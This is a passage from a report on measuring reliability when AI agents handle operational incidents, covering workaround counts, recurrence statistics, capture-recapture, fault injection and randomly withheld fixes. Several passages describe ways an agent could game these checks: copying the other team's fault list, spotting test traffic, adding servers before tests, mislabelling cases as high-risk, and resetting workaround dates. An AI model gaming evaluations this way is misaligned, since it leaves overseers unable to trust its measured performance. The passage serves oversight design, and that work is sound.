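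| Number of workarounds older than 90 days | A dated list of temporary changes | Low if the agent must list each change, higher if people have to search for them | Remove and re-create a workaround to reset its date, or call it permanent |

To calculate the first measure, the intervention rate, the company should divide interventions by customers' original requests, excluding retries. If a failing service receives three attempts for every request, dividing by attempts makes the rate look a third as high as it is. The count of interventions should include scheduled restarts and come from the platform that carries out the restarts, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's account. A sudden rise may only mean that a new version of the agent intervenes more readily, so each entry needs the agent's version number.

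Confirming a cause takes more than a plausible explanation. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a debugging agent whose default instructions reasonably require a failing test before it changes source code, and require the same test to pass afterward. The agent also inspects the program from inside while it runs. Zhang and Jiang have not yet measured how accurate the agent's repairs are.

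Someone other than the agent should write the test that confirms an incident's cause, so that it isn't based on the agent's misunderstandings. Even a good test may confirm only what triggered an overload and miss the feedback loop that sustained it, so the reviewer should also ask whether a different trigger could produce the same incident.

Because confirming each case takes a lot of work, a company could check 20 random incidents a month. After three months it would have 60, enough to estimate a share near 50% to within about 13 percentage points. The sample has to include incidents that the agent resolved without telling anyone, because otherwise the estimate would cover only the cases people were already looking at.

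The average age of workarounds can mislead because it falls when an agent adds new ones. If a company has 10 workarounds that are each 50 weeks old and the agent adds 40 more in a day, the average falls from 50 weeks to 10, although nobody has repaired anything. Adding new workarounds does not lower the number that are older than 90 days, so that count is a better measure. Version history can show when each one first appeared. Some workarounds are worth keeping, and the company can record that decision and a review date.

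### What a quiet period proves

Recurrence is good evidence that a repair failed, but its absence is much weaker evidence that a repair worked, because many faults cause trouble only now and then. For example, an unrepaired fault might cause an incident every 60 days on average, at random times, and an engineer might think there is an even chance that the latest change removed it.

| Days without a recurrence | Chance of such a quiet period if the fault is still there | Probability that the fault is gone |
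|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61% | 62% |
| 90 | 22% | 82% |
| 180 | 5% | 95% |

A company that checks for recurrence after 30 days would learn very little about a fault that causes trouble once a year. As a rule of thumb, if the company waits three times the usual interval between incidents, only one unrepaired fault in twenty would get through that period without causing another incident. For this fault, the wait would be three years, and by then the team may have replaced the code.

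The table is also valid only if the conditions for another incident keep occurring. Traffic may have fallen after a holiday, somebody may have raised the alert threshold, or the agent may be restarting the service before the fault causes visible symptoms. The same fault can also return with a different symptom, as the pagination bug did when engineers patched it in three files.

Counting the opportunities a fault has had to cause a failure works better than counting days without one. The leak in the payment service needs 72 hours of uninterrupted running to fill the memory, so a month of nightly restarts contains no such opportunity. One 100-hour run at normal traffic would be better evidence than the whole month. When people know how to trigger a fault, deliberately trying to trigger it is faster still, and Fu and colleagues used this check in their tests of agents.

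### Estimating the faults nobody has found

All these measures start from something that has already gone wrong. *Capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many faults nobody has noticed. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked.

To apply this to software, two teams search the same services without sharing their results. Suppose the first finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team came across 12 of its 30 faults in the first team's list, or 40%. If that is typical, the first team found 40% of all the faults, so there are about 40/0.4 = 100. The general formula is

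*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of faults the two teams found and *m* is the overlap. Together the teams found 58 different faults, which leaves about 42 that neither found. With an overlap of only 12, the total is uncertain by about 30 in either direction.

The estimate is too low if the teams share blind spots. Suppose the services contain 200 faults, and neither team's methods can detect 100 of them. The searches would produce the same three numbers and the same estimate of 100. Two agents built on the same language model would therefore be a poor choice. Comparing an agent that reads the code with engineers who test the running system would be better, although both will still miss some of the same faults.

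Teams that specialize too much cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one team looks mainly at code and the other mainly at configuration, they will find few faults in common even when together they have found nearly everything. Missed matches can also inflate the estimate. If the reviewers overlook 3 of the 12 matches because the teams described the same faults in different words, the estimate rises to 133.

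The method needs little data, but the company has to pay for two full searches of the same code, so it would probably limit the searches to a few important services. An agent that could read the other team's list could lower the estimate by copying faults from it. If the two lists shared 20 faults instead of 12, the estimate would fall from 100 to 60. Access controls can prevent the copying.

### Breaking things on purpose

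Companies can use fault injection (also called chaos engineering) on their own services, as researchers do in controlled tests. This can measure resilience in Holling's sense, because engineers can increase the disturbance until the service no longer recovers.

The test database that Huang and colleagues overloaded could lose 78% of its processor time for ten seconds and still recover. If a company repeated this test on a service every three months and the limit fell to 70% and then 60%, it would know the service was becoming more fragile, even if customers had seen no incidents.

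Engineers can use a smaller disturbance to measure critical slowing down without much risk. They switch off the agent on one copy of the service, add a short burst of traffic and time the recovery. In the earlier equation, a disturbance shrinks to an eighth of its size in 3 steps when *c* is 0.5 and in about 41 steps when *c* is 0.95. This difference is much easier to see than a trend in variance.

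Engineers also need to test the service with the agent switched on, because the agent's actions are disturbances too. In the VentureBeat post, Patil describes an agent that restarted a group of slow servers while other services were at peak traffic, their shared pool of database connections was 87% full, and a database was rebuilding an index. The restart caused a rush of requests to the recovering servers, and the slowdown turned into a much wider failure. Patil says a human engineer would normally check for spare capacity before running an experiment, and proposes requiring agents to do the same and to wait or call a person when capacity is low. The company would also record each restart as an experiment, including its effects on other services.

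Fault injection requires either a realistic copy of the system or careful limits on tests in production. Engineers also need time to design the tests and study the results. The main weakness of the method is that people can inject only the failures they think of. An agent could also do well on a test by recognizing it, for example from the labels on artificial traffic, or by adding servers just before a scheduled test. Its developers could tune it to a familiar set of faults without intending to cheat. Unannounced tests that change each time are harder to recognize, prepare for or tune an agent to.

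### Withholding the automatic fix

Fault injection shows how a service responds to artificial faults. To learn how an agent changes the handling of real faults, a company could send a small random sample of low-risk cases to an engineer instead of letting the agent fix them. Because the sample is random, the two groups should otherwise be similar.

The withheld alerts that clear without action show how many of the agent's interventions were unnecessary, and those that get worse show what the agent normally prevents. The company can also compare how often each group leads to a root-cause repair, which means comparing *g* with *p*, the two repair rates in the model of latent faults.

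Suppose an agent handles 400 low-risk alerts a month and the company withholds the fix in 5% of them. After six months, it can compare 120 withheld cases with 120 randomly chosen cases that the agent handled. If 24 of the withheld cases and 12 of the others led to a repair, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 19. That is just enough to conclude that people repair more causes than the agent does in such cases. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many cases.

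The people in the test may try harder than usual because they know somebody is counting. The test also can't cover severe incidents, because withholding a fix during one would be irresponsible. Even for mild incidents, the company needs a rule that applies the fix automatically if customers start to see errors. A gentler version of the test delays the fix by only ten minutes, or sets aside one faulty copy of the service for an engineer to examine.

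The test requires only a log of the random choices and their outcomes, but it takes engineers' time and slows some recoveries. An agent could game it by labelling awkward cases as high-risk to keep them out of the sample, or by relieving the symptom with some other action, such as adding servers. To prevent this, a separate program should decide which cases qualify, make the random choice and block all of the agent's actions on the selected cases.

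Withholding fixes could also reduce the number of latent faults. In the earlier model, an agent that silences 90% of incidents and repairs no faults lets the number rise from 20 to 200. If the company withheld the fix for 5% of the incidents the agent would otherwise silence, and engineers treated them like any others they see, the number would settle at about 138, avoiding about a third of the increase.
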